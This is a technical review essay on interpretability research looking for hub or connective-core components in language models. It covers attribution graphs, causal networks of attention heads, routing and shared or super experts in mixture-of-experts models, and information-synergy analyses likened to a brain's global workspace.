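In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model that Anthropic released in 2024, using sparse features instead of attention heads. They trained a transcoder with 30 million features. For each prompt, they calculated how much the active features contributed to one another and to the answer, then pruned the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.

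Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs had similar structures, with features for smallness and for opposites leading to features for largeness. Of the 27 features in the parts they had labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only ten remained in all three graphs after pruning. These counts don't estimate how much languages share in general, because the researchers had picked out the features that looked multilingual.

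Their interventions are stronger evidence. They suppressed the features for opposites and activated synonym features taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym in the right language each time, although the synonym features had to be six times as strong as normal.

They also compared the features active on translated paragraphs with those active on unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, which is a good baseline for chance overlap. Sharing was greatest in the middle layers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found shared circuits even in models trained without a dominant language.

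Features can also recur across different contexts. One that helps add a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 was active in sums, in a table of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict a journal's year of publication from its volume number. Replacing the feature with one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, so the feature helped with addition there too. This makes it a reusable specialist, but not necessarily part of a connective core, which would link specialists to one another.

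Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the available graphs are a selective sample. Limits on graph size also exclude features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, restricts attribution to the 7,500 most influential features for a prompt. A feature that contributes a little to thousands of prompts could be widely connected and still fall below the cut-off every time.

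Tracing every feature avoids that problem but doesn't show what the hubs do. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* reports that 72 features in a gene-activity model had more than 1,000 edges, against an average of 343, and the best-connected had 2,138. The paper suggests that information must flow through these hubs, but the edges run only to later layers, so a high count shows that a feature has wide influence, not that it gathers information from other features. The redundancy the paper reports also suggests that information has other routes.

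### Rocchetti: spreaders and gatherers during training

Rocchetti (2025), in *Modeling Transformers as complex networks to analyze learning dynamics*, measured causal influence between all components of Pythia-14M instead of tracing one answer backwards. The model has six layers with four attention heads each. Rocchetti built graphs for 143 of the checkpoints that the model's developers saved during training.

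To test for an edge from component i to a later component j, she set the output of i to zero and compared the output of j with its normal output. If S is the cosine similarity between the two outputs of j, there is an edge when S is below a threshold τ, with weight

wᵢⱼ = 1 − S

She tried six thresholds and used 0.7 for her main results. At that value, the ablation must rotate the output of j by at least 46 degrees. The prompt was a passage from the opening of *Harry Potter* that ends partway through the name "Dursley", which the model could complete from earlier mentions.

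The numbers of connected components and edges grew quickly during the first 20,000 training steps, as the model improved at completing the name. The number of components then fell, and both numbers fell again between about 60,000 and 80,000 steps. Over all of training, a few edges became much stronger than the rest.

Rocchetti calls components with high out-strength spreaders and those with high in-strength gatherers. After about 10,000 training steps, the main spreaders were almost always the token embedding (the vector with which each token enters the model) and the first MLP block. The gatherers kept changing. They included heads in the later layers and two MLP blocks between roughly 10,000 and 80,000 steps, after which heads in the fourth layer became more prominent. The components with the highest betweenness were mostly in the middle of the network, and three MLP blocks remained among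 them through most of training.

The stable spreaders are much less surprising than the changing gatherers. Every component depends on the embedding, because it carries the identity of the input tokens. Early components are also more likely to be spreaders because of the order of the layers, as in Wang's map, so some of this hierarchy would appear in any transformer. A comparison with random graphs that keep the order of the layers would show how much training adds. Rocchetti also selected the components above the 95th percentile, so there would be "hubs" at every checkpoint.

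The edges combine direct and indirect effects. If A influences B and B influences C, ablating A may also change C, so the graph gains an edge from A to C even if C receives no direct input from A. These extra edges shorten paths and create triangles, as correlation does. They also make betweenness hard to interpret. Path patching would separate the two effects. Cosine similarity misses changes in size, since an output that doubles without changing direction still has a similarity of 1.

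Rocchetti acknowledges that the study covers one tiny model, one task and one prompt, and that other forms of ablation could give different results. The changes in which components gather information could depend on details of the *Harry Potter* passage. Averaging over many prompts would test that, and repeating the analysis on a different kind of task would show whether the same components gather information in both.

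### GraphGhost

Dai, Long and colleagues (2025), in *GraphGhost*, combined graphs from many prompts. Their nodes are pairs of a token and a layer, such as a full stop in layer 22. They started from the last token of an answer, used transcoders to find the tokens that contributed to it, and traced those tokens back in the same way. They then merged the graphs for all questions in a data set. They did this for five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using questions on mathematics, logic and science.

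They ranked the nodes by in-degree, to find where information merges, and by PageRank, after reversing the edges at the output, to find nodes that trigger reasoning steps. Spaces, full stops and the word "the" were consistently among the top tokens by in-degree. Setting top nodes to zero could change the output markedly. In Qwen3-0.6B, zeroing "the" in layer 20 made the model switch from English to Chinese mid-answer, and zeroing the full stop in layer 25 corrected a wrong answer to a sum.

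Across many questions, muting one of the top ten PageRank nodes changed Qwen3-0.6B's answers 58% of the time on average, compared with 38% for the next ten. In Llama 3.1 8B the rates were closer, at 28% and 25%. Dai and colleagues conclude that PageRank identifies important nodes, but both the ranking and the test favor common tokens. Merging treats every "the" in a given layer as one node, so a common word collects edges from many contexts, and muting its node changes the model everywhere the word occurs. Comparing each node with an equally common token in the same layer would correct for this.

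The most influential node in each of the three models was a space character in the last layer. No later layer can read from it, so it can affect the output but can't broadcast information within the model. Full stops are a more plausible place for information to gather, but massive activations and attention sinks also often occur there. Replacing the values at full stops with their averages, as Sun, Chen and colleagues did for massive activations, would show whether their content matters.

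### Reuse is not the same as joining modules

Merging circuits can create paths that the model never uses. Suppose that on one prompt information flows from A through head H to B, and on another it flows from C through H to D. The merged graph then contains a path from A through H to D. If A and D belong to different modules, H looks like a connector hub, although no information passes from A to D. To be part of a connective core, H would have to join modules during a single computation.

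A shared component's connections can also change from task to task, and averaging over tasks would obscure these differences. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models the same facts about a small graph, then asked either whether there was a path from A to C through B or whether there was a direct edge from A to C. They slightly altered a head's output and measured how later components responded. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, one head's influence on another more than doubled from the first question to the second, while its influence on a third changed sign.

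In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, Mohapatra and Bassett edited the activity of an early layer so that the models answered about a different fact from the one the prompt asked for. Two later attention heads responded mainly to the new fact. Unlike most attention sinks, these heads carry content that varies with the task. But restoring either head's original output undid less than 2% of the edit's effect on the answer, so neither is a bottleneck on its own. Mohapatra and Bassett chose a few heads that contributed to the answer and didn't test whether those heads connect more components than other heads do.

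Only prompts that require two specialized components can show that information passes between them. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In their attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to "Sacramento". The Texas features therefore passed the result of one step to the next, but this example doesn't show whether they serve many other kinds of steps.

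Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports a later experiment in which replacing the J-space pattern for one intermediate concept, "France", with the pattern for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. It also reports that in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components read from or write to J-space patterns as ordinary ones. This is more direct evidence of gathering and broadcasting than overlap between circuits is. However, the patterns are directions in the residual stream, so the count doesn't identify any head or MLP block as the hub.

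## Shared and over-used experts in mixture-of-experts models

An ordinary transformer sends every token through every MLP block, so the same blocks appear in the circuits for many tasks. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer may have from eight to nearly 900 experts, and the router sends each token to only a few of them. An expert that receives far more tokens than the others is therefore a candidate hub.

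### Routing and the graph of experts

The router stores a vector rᵢ for each expert. If x is the residual stream at one token, expert i usually gets the score

pᵢ = exp(rᵢ·x) / Σₘ exp(rₘ·x)

The token goes to the k experts with the highest scores. If T is the set of these experts and Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, the layer computes

x′ = x + Σᵢ∈T pᵢ Eᵢ(x) + Σⱼ Sⱼ(x)

The last sum covers shared experts, which process every token whatever the scores. Many models have none.

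With 64 routed experts and k = 6, even use would give each expert 6/64, or 9.4%, of the tokens. A routed expert that received 60% would have more than six times its even share. A shared expert receives every token by design, so its high centrality is expected, and a search for hubs should compare routed experts only with one another.

In *Router Prior Bias*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) build a graph for each layer with experts as nodes. The edge between experts i and j has weight wᵢⱼ, the share of tokens for which the router picks both. They keep the strongest 10% of edges and search for communities.

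In the full graph, an expert's strength gives no information beyond its token count. Whenever the router picks an expert, it also picks k − 1 others, so the expert's strength is k − 1 times its share of tokens. With k = 6, the expert with 60% of tokens has a strength of 3.0, compared with 0.47 under even use. Each token also links all six of its experts to one another, which creates many triangles in the graph.

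Such a graph can easily seem to have a core–periphery structure, with densely linked core nodes and peripheral nodes that connect mainly to the core. If the router picked two experts independently for 60% of tokens each, it would pick both for about 36% of tokens. If it picked all experts at random and equally often, it would pick a given pair for only 0.7%. A null model therefore has to preserve how often the router picks each expert.

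A graph can also have a core without having modules. *Core-Periphery Structure in Networks* (2012) treats the two as different concepts, although a graph can have both. In its co-authorship network, the core members were spread over many communities, which is closer to what a connective core requires.

### Why some models have shared experts

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made shared experts popular. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) argued that tokens sent to different experts often need the same knowledge, so several experts waste capacity learning it. A shared expert could learn it once and let the others specialise.

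In their model with 2 billion parameters, each token used one shared expert and seven of 63 routed ones. When they disabled the shared expert and let the router pick an eighth, prediction error rose from 1.808 to 2.414 (a rise in perplexity from 6.1 to 11.2). The trained model therefore relied on its shared expert, but a model trained without one might not need it, because its routed experts could learn the same function. Training new models is a fairer test. Adding a shared expert to an older design improved most benchmark scores, but whether a model had one, two or four shared experts made almost no difference to prediction error (1.808, 1.806 and 1.811).

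Later evidence also favours shared experts in some designs. *FineRMoE* (2026) reports that models with many small experts converge poorly without a shared expert. In *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025), small networks learned to imitate one MLP block of Pythia-70M. The unexplained fraction of the block's output fell from 3.0% to 2.3% when half of the active neurons were in a shared expert.

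Designers of open-weight models still disagree. In 2025, DeepSeek-R1 had shared experts and Qwen3-30B-A3B didn't. Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, lists the designs of more recent models:

| Model (2026) | Routed experts per token | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 16 of 896 | 2 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 8 of 256 | 1 |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash | 10 of 512 | 1 |
| Meta's October model | 8 of 256 | 0 |
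| Models based on MiMo-V2.5 | 8 of 256 | 0 |

In Kimi K3.1 Pro, a shared expert processes 56 times as many tokens as the average routed one.

Some models may keep a shared expert because their routed experts receive only a compressed version of the residual stream. In an NVIDIA model from October 2026, the routed experts receive 1,024 numbers, while the shared expert receives all 4,096. But Meta's model also compresses the input to its experts and has no shared expert. Removing the shared expert simplifies the layer, and the small differences in Dai and colleagues' comparison suggest that the exact number of shared experts matters little.

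### Load balancing works against hubs

Left alone, a router may send nearly all tokens to a few experts, and the rest then get too little training to become useful. Most developers counter this during training, often with an extra penalty:

L_balance = α N Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ

Here N is the number of routed experts, fᵢ is the share of all selections that go to expert i, Pᵢ is its average score, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Under even use, fᵢ and Pᵢ are both 1/N, so the penalty is α. If the same six of 64 experts received every token with equal scores, the penalty would be 10.7α. *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) notes that the gradient flows only through Pᵢ. The penalty therefore pushes each expert's score down in proportion to fᵢ, most strongly for the busiest experts.

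*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the penalty is also meant to spread work evenly over the hardware. This can conflict with its first purpose, because a model may predict text better if its experts specialise unevenly.

The number of texts over which developers calculate fᵢ affects how much experts specialize. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Demons in the Detail* that common training software calculates fᵢ separately for each small batch, which may contain only a few texts. If those texts are all computer code, the penalty pushes the router to spread code over all experts. With this method, no expert they examined received more than 15% of the tokens in code or mathematics. When they calculated fᵢ over a much larger and more varied batch, many experts received more than 20% of the mathematics tokens.

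Perplexity also fell, from 8.17 to 8.04 in one model. To find out why, Qiu and colleagues calculated fᵢ from a small random sample of tokens drawn from the whole batch, and the improvement was almost the same. The improvement therefore came from the variety of the text, not the number of tokens.

The larger batch permits specialists but still discourages general hubs. Suppose mathematics makes up 10% of the training text. An expert that received 60% of the mathematics tokens and 3.8% of all others would have an unremarkable overall share of 9.4%. An expert that received 60% of the tokens in every subject would incur a heavy penalty. A connective core would have to serve many subjects, so a lack of heavily used experts may reflect the training rule and is weak evidence of whether the model would benefit from a core.

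Strong balancing can weaken specialists too. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026) measured how much the choice of expert reveals about the subject of a text. Each increase in α made the loads more even, but the choice of expert then revealed less about the subject. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) found that the router's vectors rᵢ were nearly three times more similar to one another with the penalty than with a balancing method that sends no gradient to the router.

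### Specialised experts

Whether experts appear specialised depends on how broadly one defines a speciality. The developers of Mixtral, an early open-weight model with eight experts per layer, found that its routing followed syntax more closely than topic. *RouterInterp* (2026) repeated their analysis on a newer model. Some experts strongly preferred one source of text, such as scientific papers or code, but the paper argues that experts typically cover a scattered collection of very narrow subjects. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that some experts in the late layers of the model OLMoE had narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, but could receive tokens from texts on any subject.

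Groups of experts match subjects better. Chakrabarti, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Mutating Expert Compression*, built joint-selection graphs for Qwen3-30B-A3B from 13 data sets. They used a measure that corrects for how often the router picks each expert:

NPMIᵢⱼ = ln(wᵢⱼ / uᵢuⱼ) / (−ln wᵢⱼ)

Here uᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives. The value is 0 if the router picks the two experts independently and 1 if it always picks them together. The experts formed communities that persisted across data sets, and routing was most distinctive for code and mathematics.

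Lee and colleagues found such communities in Moonlight-16B-A3B but not in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, although both choose six of 64 routed experts and have two shared ones. When they trained Moonlight further on mathematics, it scored 31.9% on mathematics tests with the balancing penalty reapplied, and 45.8% with the router gently held near its original choices, which also preserved its communities. Forcing the original choices preserved the communities just as well, but performance dropped sharply, so the communities themselves don't explain the higher score.

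### The standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Specialization* that a few generalists dominate among the routed experts. They divided the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam into nine domains and averaged the router's scores within each domain. In every layer, they looked for experts that ranked in the top k in more than 80% of the domains, then selected those with the best combination of high and stable rank. They call these experts a standing committee. In OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, each layer had a committee of one to five experts.

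The committees' shares of the routing weight look impressive, but the number of experts per token explains most of them. If four of the six experts that a token uses are always the same, they receive two thirds of the weight even with equal scores:

| Model and layer | Committee size | Committee's share of weight | Share with equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, layer 19 | 4 | 70.5% | 66.7% |
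| OLMoE, layer 16 | 3 | 44.0% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 33 | 5 | 67.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 46 | 3 | 50.9% | 37.5% |

Wang and colleagues found that the same committee of experts recurs in every domain, but their method may have produced much of this result. They normally recorded the router's scores only at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice prompts tend to end with the same words, such as "Answer:", whatever the subject. The committee may therefore be the experts that the router selects for that ending.

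Other results support this explanation. Lee and colleagues, who sampled tokens more widely, describe the routing of DeepSeek-V2-Lite as diffuse. *OLMoE* (2024), which introduced the model of that name, found that few pairs of experts in the same layer were often chosen for the same tokens of web text. An expert that received 60% of the tokens would often have been chosen alongside nearly all the others.

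Wang and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages. Small committees appeared again, but mostly with different members. In the 14 layers they list for both tests, only eight of the 32 committee members from the exam were also on the web-text committees. Only about one would be expected by chance, so some experts may be generalists.

Expert use is much less concentrated over ordinary text. Chakrabarti and colleagues counted expert selections for every token in a Wikipedia sample, in five layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The busiest 64 of 128 experts received 94.5% of the selections, and about 25 experts per layer received almost none. Experts in the busiest half received 11.8% of the tokens on average, less than twice the 6.25% expected under even use, so they hardly form a small core.

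To test whether the committee matters, Wang and colleagues blocked its members in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. Accuracy on the exam fell from 39% to 12%, 9% and 3% in the three layers they highlight, and the share of questions without an answer rose from 3% to more than a third. They didn't block random experts for comparison. Even on the questions it answered, the model was right only 5% to 19% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. Blocking the committee may therefore have disrupted the format of the answers as well as the reasoning behind them.

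### Super experts

Removing a few experts of another kind does even more damage. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, searched early layers for experts with extremely large outputs and skipped these whenever the router picked them. They call them super experts:

| Model | Super experts | Average accuracy on nine tests | Accuracy on school mathematics |
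|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, without reasoning | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2% → 55.0% | 89.6% → 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3% → 43.9% | 37.8% → 9.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8% → 49.4% | 57.3% → 24.3% |

Skipping the same number of random experts, even from the same layers, had almost no effect. In DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning, skipping ten of 15,677 experts cut average accuracy on five difficult tests from 75.6% to 1.8%.

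Tasks with several steps suffered most. The loss of a connective core could explain this, but so could the long answers these tasks require, in which errors accumulate. On one set of mathematics problems, the models repeated themselves in nearly every answer until they reached the length limit. DeepSeek-R1's perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 3.3 to 5.2.

Super experts are not over-used. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router gives them exceptionally high scores at the first token of a text and spreads its scores more evenly at other tokens. None of the model's three super experts is on Wang and colleagues' committee for its layer. The super experts' large outputs create the massive activations at the first token, and removing these experts reduces attention to that token by about 90%. They are the mixture-of-experts counterpart of super weights, and removing them probably damages the model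 for the same reason, the loss of a nearly constant signal. Replacing their output at the first token with its average over many texts would test this explanation.

### Do busy experts exchange information?

Experts in the same layer, like features in the same MLP layer, can't receive one another's output, so being selected together doesn't mean that they communicate. *Chain-of-Experts* (2025) changes the architecture to allow communication within a layer by routing each token a second time after the first group of experts has processed it. The second choice of experts differed from the first, so the router was responding to the intermediate result.

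In standard models, the available evidence suggests that busy experts mainly process common patterns. Wang and colleagues' committee members responded consistently to words such as "the", "in", "which" and "suppose" in several domains, while technical terms went to many different experts. Dai and colleagues likewise intended shared experts to hold common knowledge, not to carry messages between specialists. (Synergy among DeepSeek-V2-Lite's experts is a separate kind of evidence.)

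A heavily used expert could still pass information to experts in later layers through the residual stream. Activation patching could test this by showing whether specialised experts in those layers respond to the patched content. Blocking or skipping the expert can't test this, because it removes the expert's output altogether.

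## Synergy between attention heads and the claim of a core in the middle layers

A connective core has to combine information from different specialists, but a busy attention head or expert may only repeat information that the rest of the model already has. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, including Shanahan, tried to measure how much components combine information. They report that language models develop a "synergistic core" in their middle layers, much like one in the human brain. This is the most direct claim of a brain-like core in language models. Damaging the core does disproportionate harm, but the score used to identify it can be high even for unrelated heads.

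### Synergy and redundancy

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and a lamp lights up if the results differ (the exclusive-or rule). Seeing only one coin doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on, but seeing both is enough to know. Together the coins carry one bit of information about the lamp, and all of it is synergy because neither coin carries any of it alone. If the coins always match and the lamp lights up for heads, either coin is enough, so the bit is redundant. If the coins are independent and the lamp lights up whenever the first lands heads, the bit is unique to that coin.

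Partial information decomposition divides the information that two sources, X₁ and X₂, carry about a target Y in the same way:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

I(X₁;Y) = Red + Un₁

I(X₂;Y) = Red + Un₂

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With three equations and four unknowns, researchers have to define one of the parts separately, and Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, note that no definition suits every case. A common one sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual contributions:

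Red = min( I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y) )

Integrated information decomposition extends this to two parts that change over time. It breaks down the information that the pair's present state gives about its next state. At each moment, information can be redundant, unique to the first part, unique to the second, or synergistic, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. For example, information that is unique to one part now and redundant at the next moment has spread to the other part. The language model study uses two of the 16 combinations. Persistent synergy is information available only from both parts together at both moments, and persistent redundancy is information available from either part alone at both moments.

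### The synergistic workspace in the brain

Andrea Luppi and other neuroscientists had already applied this method to scans of 100 people at rest, calculating synergy and redundancy between 454 brain regions. Regions that handle sensation and movement had mainly redundant connections, while regions associated with complex thought had mainly synergistic ones. The neuroscientists proposed that the synergistic regions form a global workspace, which contains two kinds of region:

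- Gateways gather information from specialised modules. Their synergistic connections spread over many modules.
- Broadcasters send the combined information back out. Their redundant connections spread over many modules, because broadcasting leaves copies of the same information in many places.

To tell gateways from broadcasters, the neuroscientists ranked the workspace regions by participation coefficient, separately in the synergy and redundancy networks. Gateways were mostly in the default-mode network, and broadcasters were mostly in the executive control network, especially the lateral prefrontal cortex. In scans of 15 volunteers under anaesthesia and 22 patients with disorders of consciousness, the gateways integrated less information when people lost consciousness.

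These networks are undirected, so they don't show information entering through gateways or leaving through broadcasters. As in correlation networks, a link may reflect only a shared input.

### Sixty prompts and one score per head

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues followed this procedure closely, with attention heads in place of brain regions. They used 60 short prompts, ten of each of six kinds: correcting grammar, labelling parts of speech, arithmetic, common sense, imaginative writing and social situations. The model generated 100 tokens in response to each prompt. At every token t, they recorded the length of each head's output vector:

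sᵢ(t) = ‖oᵢ(t)‖

They calculated persistent synergy and persistent redundancy for every pair of heads, averaged them over the prompts, and then averaged each head's values over all pairs that included it. They ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy and took the difference between the two ranks. A head with a high score ranks higher for synergy than for redundancy. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, they used experts instead of heads.

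In Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V2 Lite, the average score was highest in the middle layers. Pythia-1B's scores had no such pattern early in training and developed it gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it. However, some heads always rank highest in a ranking, and the published curves rescale each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, so the height of the peak doesn't show how much synergy a model has.

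### Damaging and training the core

To test whether the core matters, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues switched off heads or experts one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved from those of the intact model. They ran both versions on text the intact model had written, so small differences could not build up into different texts. In all four models they tested, this order changed the probabilities more than a random order did.

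A second experiment added random noise to the query and output weights of the 25% most synergistic heads and tested the models on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. This lowered accuracy much more than adding noise to random heads, while adding noise to the most redundant heads lowered it least.

The random heads could come from any layer, so these experiments also compare the middle layers with the rest of the model. The middle layers may matter more for mathematics for reasons unrelated to synergy. A fairer control would use less synergistic heads from the same layers.

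The same limitation applies to the fine-tuning experiment, in which only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were trained. With reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's successful attempts, training the most synergistic half worked best. Its advantage had a Hedges' g of about 1.4 over a random half and about 5.0 over the most redundant half. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs, so these values are not accuracy points. With five runs per group, a g of 1.4 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 2.8, so the size of the advantage over a random half is very uncertain.

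The three halves did not differ significantly under supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that this kind of training encourages memorisation, which any part of the model can do, while reinforcement learning encourages generalisation. But the two kinds of training also used different data sets, which might explain the contrast.

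### Can unrelated heads look synergistic?

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the length of a head's output is a crude summary of what the head does. If a head copies "France" at one token and "China" at the next, the two output vectors may have the same length but different directions. The synergy is therefore between levels of activity, not between the contents that a core would combine. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, the lengths may carry even less information about content. An expert has no output when the router doesn't pick it, so the lengths would mostly reflect which experts the router chose.

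The choice of redundancy measure is also unclear. The study's methods section gives an older measure, I_min, which finds the smaller contribution separately for each possible value of the target and then averages the results. Riedl and Rosas report that the study used the simpler minimum given above. Rosas co-wrote both papers, so the later description may well be correct, but anyone trying to reproduce the results would need to know which measure was used.

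Both measures share a weakness. Imagine two independent coins that lie on a table untouched. Each coin's present state reveals one bit about the pair's next state, namely its own side, and together they reveal two bits. Both measures count the smaller contribution, one bit, as redundant. The equations then assign the other bit to synergy, although neither coin reveals anything about the other. In the full decomposition over time with the simpler minimum, persistent redundancy is correctly zero, but persistent synergy is two bits. (Negative values elsewhere in the decomposition keep the total at two.)

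Attention heads could produce the same effect. For two unrelated heads whose output lengths follow a bell curve, the simpler minimum gives

persistent synergy = −log₂(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between a head's output length at one token and at the next. If the heads differ, the weaker correlation counts. At r = 0.3 the result is 0.14 bits, and at r = 0.8 it is 1.47 bits. Heads whose activity changes slowly will therefore look synergistic even if they never interact. Middle-layer heads might well be slower, since the topic of a text changes less often than its words, and this slowness could develop during training as the hump did in Pythia-1B.

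A simple control would pair one head's activity on one prompt with another head's activity on a different prompt. The two records can't reflect any interaction between the heads, but each keeps its own pattern over time. If the middle layers still scored highest on synergy, that peak would not be evidence that heads combine information.

### Efficiency, modularity and the missing gateways

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also treated the pairwise values as edge weights. In every model, the synergy network had higher global efficiency and the redundancy network had higher modularity, as in the brain. They compared the two networks with each other but reported no values for null models.

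Slow but unrelated heads could also produce this contrast. If some heads have an r of 0.8 and the rest have an r of 0.3, the formula above gives any two slow heads an edge of 1.47 bits and every other pair an edge of 0.14 bits. The slow heads then form a densely linked core, although no head influences any other. Every pair has some synergy, so the network has short weighted paths and no separate modules. Redundancy links only heads whose activity varies together, so some redundancy modules may come from the architecture, as some communities in correlation networks do. The control with mismatched prompts would also provide a null model for efficiency.

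The study doesn't identify gateways or broadcasters among the heads. Identifying them would require dividing the model into specialised modules, such as the communities Wang found from the weights, and calculating each head's participation coefficient in both networks. The parallel with the brain therefore covers where synergy is highest and the overall shape of the networks, but not the routes into and out of a workspace.

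The analysis also omits the MLP blocks, which hold a large share of the weights, and considers only two heads at a time. It would miss an exclusive-or of three coins, because any two of the coins give no information about the result. According to Riedl and Rosas, the full decomposition is intractable for six or more sources, let alone hundreds of heads. The time steps are successive tokens, so persistent synergy doesn't trace how information moves from layer to layer within one pass.

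### If the middle layers are a core, why can researchers remove them?

Several pruning studies have found that language models can lose middle layers without much effect on their performance. *ShortGPT* argues that layers are more redundant than expected, and other researchers have trained models to skip middle layers. These findings weaken the claim that the middle layers form a core, if a core is meant to be something the model needs.

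Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reply that the pruning studies may have used tasks that don't require much integration. The middle layers would seem dispensable on such tasks even if they were essential for combining information in new ways. They cite the damage to mathematical performance and the results of reinforcement learning as support.

This is plausible, but the experiments don't test it properly. Adding noise to a head makes it write misleading values into the residual stream, whereas a pruned layer writes nothing. Noise could therefore do more harm even if the layer is dispensable. If the reply is right, removing the core should also damage difficult tasks far more than easy ones. The six kinds of prompt would allow a first comparison, since correcting "He go to school" needs less integration than resolving a moral dilemma. A better test would remove the same middle layers and measure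 the loss on two sets of questions that use the same facts, one requiring a single fact and the other a combination of two.

### A second group finds the same pattern

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, applied the same measure to three Qwen3 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They used ten school mathematics questions and let the models generate up to 2,048 tokens for each. The most synergistic heads were again in the middle layers. Gemma 3's accuracy fell the most when these heads were removed first, and the least when the most redundant heads were removed first.

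This makes a fluke unlikely, but Zhang and colleagues also used output lengths and the simpler minimum, so any flaw in those choices affects both studies. When they analysed MLP blocks alone, synergy increased gradually towards the later middle layers. The sharp peak appeared only when they included attention.

Their other experiments don't depend on synergy. They wrote short sequences that followed the same rule with different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". The model's representations of such sequences were more alike in the middle layers, where a classifier trained on one vocabulary was also better at recognising the rules in the other. Removing a middle layer's contribution changed what later layers computed more than removing an outer layer's did. The middle layers therefore seem to form abstract representations that later layers depend on, but they could do so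 without hubs connecting specialised modules. Zhang and colleagues explicitly disclaim any biological equivalence with the brain.

### Measuring synergy by intervention

A more direct approach is to remove heads singly and together and compare the effects on the answer. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) did this for ten GPT-2 heads from the circuit for choosing which of two people a sentence should name. Ten heads have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, few enough to test them all. The strongest synergy was between an induction head and an inhibition head, which had a synergy score of 0.383 and a redundancy score of 0.003. Three other heads had almost no effect in single-head patching but contributed substantially in pairs.

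Here synergy means that two heads jointly affect the output, which is closer to what a core should do. But the ten heads were already known to belong to one circuit, so the experiment can't show whether synergy is concentrated in the middle of the model. It is possible to test every pair of heads in GPT-2 Small, but not every combination.

*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) found that heads in the first layer of both GPT-2 and BERT were redundant in groups of three. This agrees with the redundancy that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found in early layers. However, the reported results cover only that layer, and the paper's measure for pairs of heads equals their mutual information, which is never negative and doesn't distinguish synergy from redundancy.

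### Other tests of a workspace

Synergy is one sign of a workspace, and ignition, the sudden jump with which a stimulus enters awareness, is another. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested for something similar by blending the input vectors of two country names in different proportions. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's early layers, the internal state followed the proportions smoothly. From about a third of the way through the model, it switched abruptly to one country or the other. The J-space also had a limited capacity, holding only about six words at a time when Claude read a list of unrelated words.

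In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues), the two neuroscientists say that ignition remains to be fully demonstrated, although they consider these later results consistent with it. They also describe a test of deliberate control in which the model read a passage that hinted at France and had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the concept from the early part of the workspace left the model's ability to name France almost intact, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it had to name a different country. The same collection contains a partial replication by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind on an open-weight model. These results support the claim that there is a workspace in the middle layers, but not that it is made up of particular heads.

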